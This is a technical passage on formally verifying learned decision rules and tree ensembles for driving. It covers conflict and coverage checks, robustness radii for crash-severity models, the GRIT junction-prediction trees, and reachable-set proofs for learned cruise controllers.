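Some programs learn sets of rules without a tree, and these sets often contain contradictions from the start. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) took pairs of rules with different answers and used a solver to check whether one input could satisfy both. This was possible for about 50 percent of the pairs learned by the program Orange and 99 percent of those learned by Boomer. Boomer combines the outputs of many rules by design, so overlaps are normal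 for it, but nobody can tell the final answer from a single rule.

*Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) describes how business software handles overlapping rules. A table of rules can forbid overlaps, allow them only if the rules agree, or apply the rule with the highest priority, which may be the one listed first. The meaning of a rule may then depend on how the software resolves conflicts, as *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) points out. In the edited example, a gap of 2.2 seconds leads to braking if the braking rules come first and to steady speed if "keep speed" comes first. A proof about such a rule set therefore has to include the order of the rules.

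### Properties worth checking

| Property | What the solver looks for | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | An input that satisfies no rule | A gap of 1.7 seconds after a careless edit |
| No conflict | An input that satisfies two rules with different answers | "Brake" and "keep speed" at the same gap |
| No forbidden output | An input in a stated region that gets a forbidden answer | "Keep speed" at a gap under one second |
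| Expected direction | Two inputs that differ in one respect, with answers that change the wrong way | Weaker braking at a shorter gap |

Checking for gaps and contradictions requires no knowledge of driving, so engineers can run these checks automatically after every edit. A solver normally returns one uncovered combination of input values at a time. Calvanese and colleagues instead treat each rule as a box in a space with one dimension per input, and their program lists whole regions that no box covers. This is more useful for repairs because engineers can see how large a region the missing rule has to cover.

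Checking that an output moves in the right direction as an input changes takes two copies of the rules, one for each input value. To look for a violation in the small tree, the constraints would make the road equally wet in both copies and require less braking at the shorter gap. Checking two copies together can be slow. For one of Kumar's ensembles, this direct check took 480 seconds, while checking each of the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds in total. If no tree's output ever falls as the shaking gets stronger, their sum can't fall either. If a tree fails, the separate checks don't settle the question, because the other trees can outweigh it and the ensemble can still behave correctly.

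A rule set should also give the same answer for two names that mean the same thing. In the list of collision types that Wang and colleagues used to unify their crash data, "rear-end" (code 2) and "front to rear" (code 8) have practically identical definitions. "Head on" (code 6) and "front to front" (code 9) also share a definition. A tree that splits at code 7 could give different predictions for the same crash depending on which name the officer chose.

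Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that passing a couple of generic checks usually isn't enough to ensure safety. For example, a rule set that always answers "brake to a stop" covers every case, has no conflicts, and never brakes less hard as the gap shrinks.

### A query on New York's third rule

The third New York rule, which predicts injury or death, doesn't match the explanation that Wang and colleagues give for it: no pedestrian or cyclist, more than two vehicles and no police officer in control. To get a concrete counterexample, we ask for a crash that satisfies the rule and has both a pedestrian collision and an officer. This one does:

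| Field | Value | Condition in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist action | Unknown | Unknown |
| Event | Collision with pedestrian | Anything except collision with cyclist |
| Vehicles | 2 | At least 2 |
| Traffic control | Officer | Anything except flashing light or none |

This crash contradicts every part of the explanation. Conversely, a three-car collision at a junction with no traffic control and no pedestrian nearby fits the explanation, but the rule doesn't apply to it because the rule excludes the traffic-control value "none".

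The people who wrote the formula misread it, even though it is only a few lines long and uses ordinary words. A solver can't establish whether they intended the formula or the explanation. But a driving AI would run the formula, so anyone who relied on the explanation would have approved a different rule from the one it describes.

The three New York rules are also longer than they need to be. A condition is redundant if removing it never changes the answer. In the third rule, "the action is unknown" is redundant, because the first rule already predicts injury whenever the action is known. The condition that excludes cyclists is also redundant, because the second rule covers every collision with a cyclist in which the action is unknown. In our simplified version, the rules predict injury if the record gives an action for a pedestrian or cyclist, or the vehicle hit a cyclist, or at least two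 vehicles crashed under a traffic control other than a flashing light. This version makes it much harder to believe that the third rule is about crashes without pedestrians. Such redundancy is common in trees. Siala and colleagues analyzed classification trees from scikit-learn, a popular program, and found redundancy in all 175 trees that their analysis finished in time. On average, a third of the conditions were redundant.

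All three New York rules predict injury, so they don't cover crashes where the tree predicted no injury, such as one between two cars at a junction without traffic control. We estimate from the tree's published scores that it predicted injury in about 7 percent of the test crashes (the share of crashes with injuries, 0.30, times the recall, 0.207, divided by the precision, 0.845). If the rules match the tree, at least 93 percent of the crashes satisfy none of them. A program that supervises a car with these rules needs an explicit answer for such cases and must not treat "no rule applies" as "safe".

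### GRIT: predicting where other cars are going

*GRIT* is the most detailed example of this kind of checking on learned driving trees. The system predicts which exit another vehicle will take at a junction. Brewitt and colleagues trained its trees on drone recordings of three German junctions and a roundabout. The inputs include the vehicle's speed, acceleration, lane and angle within the lane, and its distance from the vehicle in front and any oncoming vehicle. The system has 47 trees, one for each combination of exit and manoeuvre, and each applies at most seven tests.

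Each tree returns a likelihood, which measures how well the vehicle's behaviour fits a particular exit. GRIT multiplies this likelihood by the exit's frequency in the training data, then rescales the results to add up to one. The solver receives this arithmetic along with the trees. Checking a property took 65.2 milliseconds per tree on average. GRIT was about as accurate as a neural network at two of the junctions and slightly less accurate at the third and at the roundabout.

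One property concerned a T-junction where cars from the west have one lane for turning left and another for going straight on. The researchers expected that a car in the correct lane for an exit would always get the highest probability for that exit. They proved this for the left turn, but for going straight on the solver found a counterexample:

| Input or output | Value |
|---|---|
| Lane | Straight on |
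| Speed | 0 |
| Acceleration | −1 |
| Angle in lane | 0.03 radians to the left (about 2 degrees) |
| Vehicle in front | Stationary, 32.87 metres ahead |
| Likelihood of going straight on | 0.049 |
| Likelihood of turning left | 0.924 |
| Probability of going straight on | 0.2014 |
| Probability of turning left | 0.7985 |

The likelihoods favour the left turn by 19 to 1, but the final probabilities favour it by only 4 to 1. By our calculation, this means going straight on was nearly five times as common as turning left in the training data. Brewitt and colleagues consider the prediction reasonable because the car is slow, decelerating and angled to the left. An angle of two degrees seems weak evidence for that much confidence, particularly when a stationary vehicle ahead could explain the braking.

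They then proved a weaker property, that a car in the straight-on lane always gets a probability above 0.2 for going straight on. The counterexample has a probability of 0.2014, barely above that bound. The property is also too weak to help a planner much, because it allows GRIT to assign a probability of almost 0.8 to the wrong exit.

Brewitt and colleagues also checked two properties on all 47 trees. The first was that being in the correct lane for an exit never lowers the likelihood of that exit, all else being equal. It held for 43 trees. In one of the four failures, a vehicle in the wrong lane for a turn was moving slowly. The researchers argue that its high likelihood of turning makes sense because it might have slowed down to turn. But the property compares two vehicles at the same low speed, and the one in the wrong lane got the higher likelihood. Low speed can't explain that difference,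 so this looks like a real fault in the tree.

The other property covers a car that has stopped with no stationary vehicle ahead of it. The car may be waiting for oncoming traffic to pass before it turns, so an oncoming vehicle should never lower the likelihood of a turn across that vehicle's path. This held for 44 trees. But the formula in the paper's appendix only compares an oncoming vehicle at a distance of 20 with one at 100, and it fixes the vehicle in front at one speed and distance. The result therefore does not cover an oncoming vehicle 40 metres away.

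### Rule, property or input?

A counterexample can reveal a fault in the rules, in the property or in the range of inputs that the solver may use. Engineers should run it on the actual software before deciding which is at fault. Kumar did this for every counterexample, after matching the solver's numbers to the model's 32-bit precision. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note that the order of operations also matters, because adding the trees' outputs and then dividing can round differently from dividing each output first.

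If the software gives the same answer, someone who knows about driving has to judge it. In one OGRIT check, the property itself was faulty. It stated that a car waiting at a junction is more likely to be turning right across traffic if oncoming vehicles might be hidden than if the road is visibly empty. The solver found a counterexample in which another car was stopped 8.5 metres in front. That car explains the wait, and the researchers had forgotten to rule it out.

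People also make mistakes when they translate a property into logic. The OGRIT paper's formula for this property omits the condition that the car has stopped, and its inequality points the opposite way from the sentence describing it. In the GRIT appendix, the sentence about the left-turn lane is followed by a formula about the lane for going straight on. These may only be printing errors, but a solver given the wrong formula would still prove or refute it. Testing each formula by hand on one case that should pass and one that should fail helps catch such mistakes.

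If the property is right and the input is possible, the rule is wrong. The repair depends on the size of the fault, which one counterexample doesn't show. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that measures it for one kind of property. The program counts all the regions of the input space in which a small change to chosen inputs flips an ensemble's answer.

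Repairs can reduce accuracy. When Kumar retrained the ensemble so that three of its four inputs could push the prediction only in the expected direction, accuracy fell from 82.5 to 69.3 percent and three of the four properties still failed. A different type of tree model, with all four inputs constrained, violated only one property but classified just 67.2 percent of the test sites correctly. The training method can enforce a direction, but it can't guarantee a threshold or a combination of conditions. Weakening the property, as Brewitt and colleagues did, is easier, but engineers should justify each change with a reason based on driving, because if they weaken the property every time a proof fails, it ends up describing what the tree does instead of what it should do.

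### Limiting the inputs without hiding hazards

GRIT's counterexample has a speed of zero and a negative acceleration. A stationary car can't slow down any further, but the tree receives measurements, which can show this combination. If software calculates acceleration from the change in speed over the past two seconds, a car that slows from 2 metres per second to a halt in that time has a measured speed of 0 and a measured acceleration of −1 metre per second squared. The solver should therefore consider this input, along with every other combination of values the sensors and software can report.

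Excluding the input might not remove the problem. A tree gives the same answer throughout a leaf's region, and the solver returns an arbitrary point in that region. The region might also include an ordinary case, such as a car moving at 1 metre per second and braking. Engineers can check this by requiring a speed above zero and running the query again.

Some limits are safe because they follow from definitions. For example, a gap can't be both under one second and over two. GRIT would probably benefit from another limit of this kind. Its encoding lets the distances to the two exits vary separately, although the road layout and the car's lane determine one distance from the other. Without that link, the solver may return a case in which the car is in two places at once.

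Limits based on what is common in the data are much riskier. Kumar found counterexamples where training data were sparse, and suggests that requiring counterexamples to be close to the training data could be a useful middle ground. For driving, this would exclude the rare hazards that most need checking. Even generous limits can exclude real cases. Kumar rounded the range of each input to convenient numbers, and two of the 7,291 real sites fell outside those ranges.

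In crash data, a pedestrian hit at night with no witnesses could easily be recorded as both "collision with pedestrian" and "pedestrian action unknown". The two values look inconsistent, and a limit that forbids the pair would remove the awkward New York example above, but it could also exclude real crashes. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, notes in a coding manual that state crash files often contain too little detail about crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. Before adopting a limit, engineers should count how many real records it would exclude, and look at each one if there are only a few.

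Engineers should also check that the limits don't contradict each other or the property's own conditions. Suppose one limit requires gaps of at least one second and the property is about gaps under one second. No input satisfies both, so the solver reports that the property holds, and it would report the same for the opposite property. To catch this, engineers can use the solver to search for any input that satisfies the limits and the property's conditions, ignoring the rules' answer. If it finds none, the proof gives no information about how the rules behave.

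## Measuring how much an input can change before the answer does

Sensors and crash records both contain errors, so engineers need to know how wrong an input can be before the rules give a different answer. Researchers call the smallest change that does this the robustness radius. For a model f and an input x, it is

r* = min ‖δ‖∞ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

where δ lists the change to each input value and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of those changes, ignoring signs. If the speed changes by 0.2 and the distance by 0.3, the change as a whole counts as 0.3. In the small tree for following another car, a gap of 2.3 seconds gives "keep speed". The answer changes once the gap falls below two seconds, so the radius is 0.3 seconds.

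Sometimes a very small change to the input is enough to change the answer. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows a boosted ensemble that classifies an 80 km/h sign as a 30 km/h sign after barely visible changes to the image. No colour value changed by more than 3 on a scale of 256.

A radius describes one input. To describe a whole model, researchers either average the radius over many test cases or fix an allowed change and report the verified error, which is an upper bound on the share of test cases the model can get wrong when inputs may change by that amount. A case counts towards the verified error if the model already gets it wrong or if the program can't prove that the answer stays the same.

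### Boxes for a single tree

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute the exact radius of a single tree in time proportional to its size. Each leaf has a box, with one interval per input variable, that contains exactly the inputs that reach the leaf. The intervals are unlimited at the root, and each question on the way down narrows one of them. For example, the box for the "brake hard" leaf in the small tree contains wet roads with gaps under two seconds.

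An input reaches a box when each value outside its interval moves to the nearest end of that interval. The largest of these moves is the distance to the box, and the radius is the smallest distance to any box with a different answer.

We can work this out for the New York rules. The printed rules list codes rather than thresholds, so we assume each threshold is halfway between two codes. In our example, two cars collide where there is no traffic control. The crash's codes are 5 for the pedestrian's action (unknown), 4 for the event (collision with a motor vehicle), 2 for the number of vehicles and 1 for traffic control (none). None of the three rules applies, so the answer is "no injury". The table lists how far each value would have to move for each rule to apply.

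| Rule | Action (5) | Event (4) | Vehicles (2) | Traffic control (1) | Distance to the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, to get below 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.5, to get below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, to get above 1.5 | 0.5 |

The radius is therefore 0.5. The second rule is seven times as far away as the others, but only because the list of events starts with cyclists and puts motor vehicles fifth. The order of the codes also affects the radius for pedestrians. When a single car hits a pedestrian and the rules predict injury, the radius is 1.5 if the pedestrian was "in the roadway" (code 3) and 4.5 if the pedestrian was crossing without a signal (code 0). The second prediction looks three times as robust, although one wrong entry would overturn either.

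The radius also depends on the exact position of the thresholds. If the learning program had written the first condition as "below 5" instead of "below 4.5", the radius of the two-car crash would fall from 0.5 to practically zero, even though the two versions of the tree would agree on every record that anyone could enter.

### One leaf from each tree

In an ensemble, a single input has to reach one leaf in every tree, so the boxes of those leaves have to overlap. Here is an invented ensemble that brakes if its total score is positive:

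| Tree | Leaf | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gap at most 2.0 seconds | +1.5 |
| A | Gap above 2.0 seconds | −1 |
| B | Gap at most 2.4 seconds | −1 |
| B | Gap above 2.4 seconds | +1 |
| C | Gap at most 1.5 seconds | +3 |
| C | Gap above 1.5 seconds | −1 |

At a gap of 2.2 seconds the total is −3, so the car keeps its speed. If the measurement may be off by 0.3 seconds, the true gap is between 1.9 and 2.5. The answer can't change within that range, because the highest total from leaves that overlap is −0.5. Adding the highest scores within reach separately gives 1.5 (1.5 from A, 1 from B and −1 from C), which suggests that the car might brake. No input can produce that total, because A's score requires a gap of at most 2.0 and B's requires one above 2.4.

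Chen and colleagues turn this into a graph problem. They draw a point for each leaf within reach and connect two points if their leaves' boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all connected to each other. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, the whole set shares a common region, which isn't always true of other shapes, such as circles. Every clique with one leaf from each tree therefore corresponds to a possible input, and the program has to find out whether any such clique has a total that changes the answer.

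Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that this problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but unless P = NP, which is an open question, no algorithm can settle every case in time polynomial in the ensemble's size. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d inputs, Chen and colleagues show that the time grows at worst like n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. The second expression is a polynomial if the number of inputs is fixed, but it is still very large for crash records with around ten fields. With 100 trees, eight leaves each and nine inputs, it is 1,600^9, or about 7 × 10^28.

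The practical method computes only a lower bound on the radius. It divides the trees into small groups, finds every clique within each group and treats each clique as a single leaf with its own box and score. Then it adds up the highest score from each group. This sum is never too low, but it can be too high because leaves from different groups may not overlap. The method may therefore fail to prove that a stable answer is stable, but it never reports an unstable answer as stable.

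In the invented ensemble, adding scores tree by tree proves that the answer is stable for changes of up to 0.2 seconds. Grouping trees A and B extends the proof to every change below 0.7 seconds. That is the true radius, because at a gap of 1.5 seconds tree C contributes +3 and the car brakes. For larger ensembles, the program can keep merging groups, and the bound is valid whenever it stops. If it merges all the trees into one group, the bound is exact.

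Chen and colleagues tested the grouping method on nine datasets. For normally trained ensembles, its average bound was between 66 and 100 percent of the exact radius, and it was between 3.4 and 3,163 times as fast as an exact solver. The largest speedup was on a physics dataset, where the exact solver took 68 minutes per case and the grouping method took 1.3 seconds. Its bound there was 79 percent of the exact radius.

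### Exact solvers, and ensembles built for them

Exact solvers come in several kinds. VeriGB, a tool by Einziger and colleagues, discards unreachable leaves, then gives the trees and the allowed change to a logic solver like those used for checking rule sets. Mixed-integer programming represents the choice of leaves with yes-or-no variables and searches directly for the smallest change. SILVA tracks whole boxes of inputs through the trees.

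All of these methods can become slow as ensembles grow. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, timed mixed-integer programming on random forests of 5 to 125 trees, with depths of 3 to 9. Verification time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the number of trees and their depth. Boosted ensembles took about a tenth as long to verify as most random forests, although differences in size may explain part of that gap.

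Difficulty also varies a lot from case to case. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, ran SILVA on 101 trees that distinguish handwritten digits. It left 434 of about 4,200 test images undecided after one second each, and 166 after ten minutes each.

Their solution is to train ensembles that are easy to check. If two trees use the same input, their thresholds for it must be more than twice the allowed change apart, so that no allowed change can push the input across thresholds in both trees. The closest thresholds in the invented ensemble are 2.0 and 2.4 seconds, so it meets this condition for any allowed change below 0.2 seconds. Within that limit, one tree's worst case never rules out another's, so adding up the worst case from each tree gives the exact answer. A program using this shortcut checked all the test images in a total of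 129 seconds.

This approach loses some accuracy. With 101 trees, the largest loss was on a malware dataset, where accuracy fell from 98 to 88 percent. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to boosted ensembles and lost no accuracy for the kind of change described so far. On pictures of clothing, with the largest allowed change, its program verified 500 cases in 4 seconds, while SILVA took 3,448 seconds. SILVA was faster on digits with the smallest allowed change, taking 1 second compared with 13.

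This approach might work less well for driving rules. The datasets in both studies have between 254 and 784 inputs, which makes it easy to keep thresholds apart. Crash records have about ten fields, and a yes-or-no field has only one useful threshold, so only one tree in the ensemble could use that field. We expect a larger loss of accuracy than in the two studies, but this would need testing.

Other training methods are designed to produce larger radii rather than faster checks. Gerlach and colleagues compared six of them with ordinary training. On a fraud dataset, an ordinary random forest classified 77 percent of cases correctly, but only 10 percent once each input could change by 0.00015. A forest trained with the Groot method scored 77 and 76 percent, but took 2.5 seconds to train instead of 0.3. On some other datasets, such as one about income, the ordinary forest was already about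 as robust as the specially trained ones.

### The crash study's results

Wang and colleagues applied Chen's program, which checks 1,000 test crashes by default, to their crash models. The table gives the results for an allowed change of 0.3, with the trees grouped in pairs. The last column shows the share of crashes that injured someone, which we calculated earlier.

| State | Ordinary error of the ensemble | Verified error | Average bound on the radius | Error of always answering "no injury" |
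|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 24.5% | 77% | 0.23 | 30.0% |
| Maryland | 32.7% | 40% | 0.59 | 37.3% |
| Washington | 22.2% | 44% | 0.56 | 27.9% |
| Arizona | 28.3% | 49% | 0.51 | 31.0% |

New York's ensemble is right about roughly three quarters of crashes, but it can be proven to stay right when the inputs change for less than a quarter. Maryland's ensemble has the highest ordinary error but the lowest verified error. Wang and colleagues consider the Maryland and Arizona models the most robust and suggest that larger datasets may be part of the reason, but their figures show that Washington's model is more robust than Arizona's.

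New York's 77 percent is mostly a result of the coarse search. With the same model and the same allowed change, grouping the trees in fours instead of pairs lowered the verified error to 49 percent. Keeping the pairs but also checking whether each pair overlapped with the next lowered it to 32 percent. The true figure therefore lies between about 24 and 32 percent, and 77 percent is a valid but very loose bound. A ranking of states based on the coarse setting may reflect how hard each ensemble is to search more than how robust it is.

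The average bound also depends on the settings. When the researchers switched off the search for larger changes, New York's average dropped from 0.23 to 0.07. Without this search, the program assigned a bound of exactly 0.3 to every proven crash and zero to every other crash.

With the search on, each of these averages equals 1 minus the verified error, to within 0.01. We would see this if almost every crash had a bound close to either 0 or 1. A likely explanation is that the thresholds sit on the codes themselves, for example "below 2". A tiny decrease would then move a crash with code 2 across the threshold, while a crash with code 1 would have to change by a full step. If the thresholds were halfway between unscaled codes, a change of 0.3 could never cross one, and the verified error would equal the ordinary error. So the study's radii may largely reflect where the training software happened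 to put its thresholds.

### A rule that never changes its answer

A rule that always answers "no injury" is useless, yet it has an infinite radius because no change to the input can change its answer. Calzavara and colleagues make this point in their 2023 paper and therefore distinguish stability, which requires the answer to stay the same, from robustness, which also requires it to be correct.

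Even that isn't enough for crash data. The constant rule is correct whenever nobody was hurt, which is most of the time, and its verified error equals its ordinary error. The last column of the table shows that this error is lower than the ensemble's verified error in all four states. In New York it is also below the 32 percent from the most thorough search. Choosing a model by verified error alone would mean picking the constant rule in every state, and that rule would miss every crash that injured someone.

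A training method that rewards robustness can produce models that mostly predict the more common class. Gerlach and colleagues also selected for ordinary accuracy to prevent this, but they still suspect that some of their boosted ensembles gained robustness this way.

A simple remedy is to calculate verified error separately for the crashes that injured someone. The constant rule then scores 100 percent, the worst possible result. The trained ensembles would also have high error. Maryland's ensemble has a recall of 36 percent, so its verified error on these crashes would be at least 64 percent.

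### Counting changed fields

A change of 0.3 is meaningless for a category stored as a number, since no junction has a traffic control of 1.3. Einziger and colleagues avoid this by letting whole-number inputs change only to other whole numbers, so a permitted change of 0.3 leaves every code as it was. A permitted change of 1 can alter a code, but only to an adjacent one, so "officer" can become "none" or "railway crossing" but not "stop sign", which also makes little sense.

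Giving each category its own yes-or-no field removes the arbitrary order and makes any switch between categories a change of size 1. But the size of a change is the largest change to any single input, so an allowance of 1 lets every category in the record switch at once.

It is better to count the fields that have to change, and let each of them take any value. This treats all wrong entries alike, whatever their codes. Here are the results for the New York rules:

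| Crash | Answer | Fields that must change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no traffic control, no known pedestrian action | No injury | 1 | Traffic control becomes "stop sign" |
| One car hits a pedestrian in the roadway | Injury | 1 | Action becomes "unknown" |
| One car hits a cyclist in the roadway | Injury | 2 | Action becomes "unknown" and event becomes "collision with fixed object" |
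| Two cars and a cyclist in the roadway, at a stop sign | Injury | 3 | The same two changes, and traffic control becomes "none" |

An engineer can judge whether each of these mistakes is likely. The second row is the most worrying, because an officer who doesn't know what the pedestrian was doing could easily enter "unknown". The engineer couldn't have seen this risk from the earlier radius of 1.5.

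The count weights all fields equally, although an officer is much less likely to get the number of vehicles wrong than the light or the weather. If a second person recoded a sample of crashes, researchers could measure how often each field is wrong and give more weight to the more likely mistakes.

Programs can already compute this kind of robustness. Calzavara and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles to detect spam web pages with 96 percent accuracy. The ensembles' answers were guaranteed to be correct in 91 percent of cases if an opponent could change any one input, 86 percent with two inputs and 79 percent with three. Verifying 500 cases took 2 seconds, compared with 902 seconds for mixed-integer programming on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. When an input can take any value, keeping thresholds apart no longer helps, so no two trees can use the same input. New York's nine fields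 would then allow at most nine trees.

These measurements all start from particular test cases, whereas the program by Naik and colleagues counts unstable regions across the whole input space. It measures the size of a change by how many thresholds the change crosses, and in most of their experiments the researchers allowed one. Coded categories are again a weakness, because the number of thresholds crossed depends on the order of the codes. Counting is also slow. With a limit of half an hour per case, the program finished 1,552 of 3,194 cases, and fewer than half of those with more than 400 thresholds.

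### Errors in measured speed and distance

The robustness radius is much more meaningful when it is calculated for the raw measurements than for the time gap derived from them. Suppose a car's distance reading can be off by up to 1 metre and its speed reading by up to 0.5 metres per second. At 30 metres per second and a distance of 66 metres, the car measures a gap of 2.2 seconds. In the worst case the true gap is 65 divided by 30.5, or 2.13 seconds, and "keep speed" is still the right answer according to the small tree. At 5 metres per second and a distance of 11 metres, the measured gap is again 2.2 seconds, but the true gap could be 10 divided by 5.5, or 1.82 seconds, so the car should be braking. The radius is 0.2 seconds in both cases, but it covers the measurement error only at the higher speed.

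Engineers should therefore work out the possible error for each situation. The box method allows this because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it works for any box of inputs, with a different range for each input. Engineers can give a failed sensor its full range. If the gap is between 2.1 and 2.5 seconds, for instance, the small tree's output is "keep speed" for any wetness reading, but if the gap is 1.5 seconds, how hard the car brakes depends on the wetness reading.

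Published radii usually don't reflect sensor errors in this way. Chen and colleagues rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1 so that they could compare datasets. If speeds run up to 50 metres per second and gaps up to 10 seconds, a change of 0.1 means 5 metres per second in speed and 1 second in gap. Gerlach and colleagues chose the allowed change for each dataset so that an ordinary random forest would lose about a tenth of its correct answers. This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but a radar's error doesn't depend on how fragile the model using its readings is.

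Some errors are large. If a camera misses the car ahead, the measured distance disappears or jumps to that of the next car. Noise may also have no firm limit. If one reading in a thousand is off by more than the allowed amount, the proof doesn't cover that reading, and a car that takes ten readings a second will get one about every 100 seconds. A larger allowance would cover more of these readings, but fewer answers would then be provably stable.

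### When a small radius is a fault

Every rule with a threshold has inputs where a tiny change alters the answer. For example, a rule that brakes below two seconds brakes at 1.999 seconds but not at 2.001. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that if a model's decisions depend on continuous inputs, requiring stability everywhere is bound to produce counterexamples.

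Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, tried to separate faults from unavoidable changes of answer. They ran Chen's program around 2,200 test points of a published model and found 258 places where a small change to the input flipped the answer. They then looked at the nearby training examples. In 35 cases these had different labels, so a change of answer was to be expected. In 137 cases they all had the same label, which suggests a fault. The other 86 cases had too few nearby examples to judge.

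The last group deserves particular attention in driving rules because rare hazards have few examples near them. Even when the nearby examples agree, a rule that differs from them isn't necessarily wrong. If the recorded drivers all kept their speed at a gap of one second, for example, a rule that starts braking there may be an improvement.

Chandra and colleagues also search for what they call glitches, where the answer flips and then flips back within a narrow range as one input rises. An ensemble that brakes at gaps of 1.90 and 1.94 seconds but not at 1.92 would have one. They found glitches in almost every model they examined, and in most cases their program could handle ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, eight questions deep, in about an hour and a half. An engineer can call such a glitch a fault without knowing anything about the sensors, because no sensible reason to brake disappears at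 1.92 seconds and returns at 1.94.

Near an ordinary threshold, the engineer has to ask whether both answers would be safe. If a car can safely either keep its speed or brake gently at any gap between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds, a measurement error of 0.1 seconds around a two-second threshold does no harm, even though the radius there is almost zero.

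## Proving that a car following learned rules avoids collisions

Whether an answer is safe depends on what happens after the car acts on it. The small tree for following another car tells the car to brake at 2 m/s² on a dry road when the gap is under two seconds. A car approaching a stationary queue at 30 m/s therefore starts braking about 60 metres away. But stopping from that speed at 2 m/s² takes 225 metres, so the car hits the queue at about 26 m/s. The tree gave the specified answer at every moment before the collision, so a solver that checks one answer at a time would find no error.

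Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that a state can be safe now even though no available action will keep it safe. They call the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable the losing set. For a car that closes on a stationary or steadily moving vehicle at w m/s and can brake at b m/s², this set contains every distance to that vehicle under w²/(2b) metres. At 30 m/s and 4 m/s², that is 112.5 metres. A proof that the car avoids collisions therefore has to model how the rules, the car's motion and the other traffic interact over time.

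### Following every possible drive at once

*Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) describes the three things such a proof needs: a set of possible starting states, a length of time, and a set of unsafe states, such as those where two cars are less than two metres apart. The program computes the reachable set from the starting states and checks whether it overlaps the unsafe set.

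In an invented example, the car ahead holds 20 metres per second. Our car is travelling at 25, between 50 and 54 metres behind it on a dry road. The small tree makes a decision once a second.

| Time (s) | Own speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Gap (s) | Tree's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 to 54 | 2.00 to 2.16 | Keep speed |
| 1 | 25 | 45 to 49 | 1.80 to 1.96 | Brake gently |
| 2 | 23 | 41 to 45 | 1.78 to 1.96 | Brake gently |
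| 3 | 21 | 39 to 43 | 1.86 to 2.05 | Brake gently below 42 m, otherwise keep speed |
| 4, if it braked | 19 | 39 to 42 | 2.05 to 2.21 | Keep speed |
| 4, if it kept its speed | 21 | 41 to 42 | 1.95 to 2.00 | Brake gently below 42 m, otherwise keep speed |

Each row covers infinitely many drives. After three seconds the range includes values on both sides of a threshold, so the program splits it there and follows each part separately. *VESPA* (2026) uses this method for decision trees that control a vehicle or robot. It splits each set of states at the tree's thresholds, so that the tree assigns a single action to each piece.

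The program also has to check what happens between decisions. A car that brakes from 21 to 19 metres per second over one second can be 39 metres behind the car ahead at the start and end of that second, but only 38.75 metres behind halfway through.

The number of pieces could grow very quickly if the program kept them all separate, so it often draws one box around several. A box around both pieces at four seconds covers speeds from 19 to 21 metres per second and distances from 39 to 42 metres. It includes a speed of 21 metres per second at a distance of 39 metres, which no drive in the example can produce at that time. Such an over-approximation never leaves out a possible state, but it can raise a false alarm. If the box includes any unsafe states, the engineer has to try smaller boxes or look for an actual collision.

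A proof usually covers a limited time, such as 20 seconds. It can cover unlimited time if all the states at one step lie within the set from the step before, because no new states can then appear. "Safe" means that no drive the model allows, from the given starting states and within the given time, reaches an unsafe state. In the example, the model assumes that the leader never brakes. If the leader could brake at up to 4 m/s², it would travel between 18 and 20 metres in the first second, and the range of distances would widen.

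Fan and colleagues extended the method to cars whose equations of motion are unknown. Their program simulates a drive from one state in a group of starting states, then widens it by a bound on how far drives from the other states can move away from it. If the widened drive stays clear of the unsafe set, the program accepts the group. If the simulated drive itself enters the unsafe set, it is a counterexample. Otherwise, the program divides the group and repeats the check on each part.

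They applied this to two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, where the front car brakes mildly and the rear car brakes moderately after a delay. They divided the starting distances (40 to 50 metres) and reaction times (0.7 to 2.4 seconds) into 170 combinations. For the combination with the shortest distance and slowest reaction, the worst possible impact speed was 17.5 metres per second, which is more useful to an engineer than a verdict of "unsafe". However, the program uses a few dozen simulations to learn a bound on how far drives can diverge, and the guarantee holds only if that bound is correct.

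### A cruise controller learned from human drivers

In *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019) applied reachable-set analysis to a controller learned from recordings of highway traffic. They believed it was the first formally verified cruise control learned from data.

The controller uses the distance to the car ahead, the difference in speed, and its own speed. A clustering algorithm finds ten typical combinations of these values, lettered a to j, and labels each moment of a recording with the nearest one. Each recorded drive becomes a string of these labels, called events, with the times between them. The times matter because moderate and harsh braking can produce the same events. A second algorithm uses the strings to learn an automaton, which is a set of states with rules about which event leads from one state to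 another.

The researchers then group states that tend to occur in the same sequences into modes, and fit a formula for each mode:

acceleration = C₁ × (leader's speed − own speed) + C₂ × (distance − desired distance)

The desired distance is α + β × the car's own speed, and the algorithm sets all four constants from the recordings. In effect, the events are the conditions of the learned rules and the formulas are their actions. The team also made a simpler version with a single mode.

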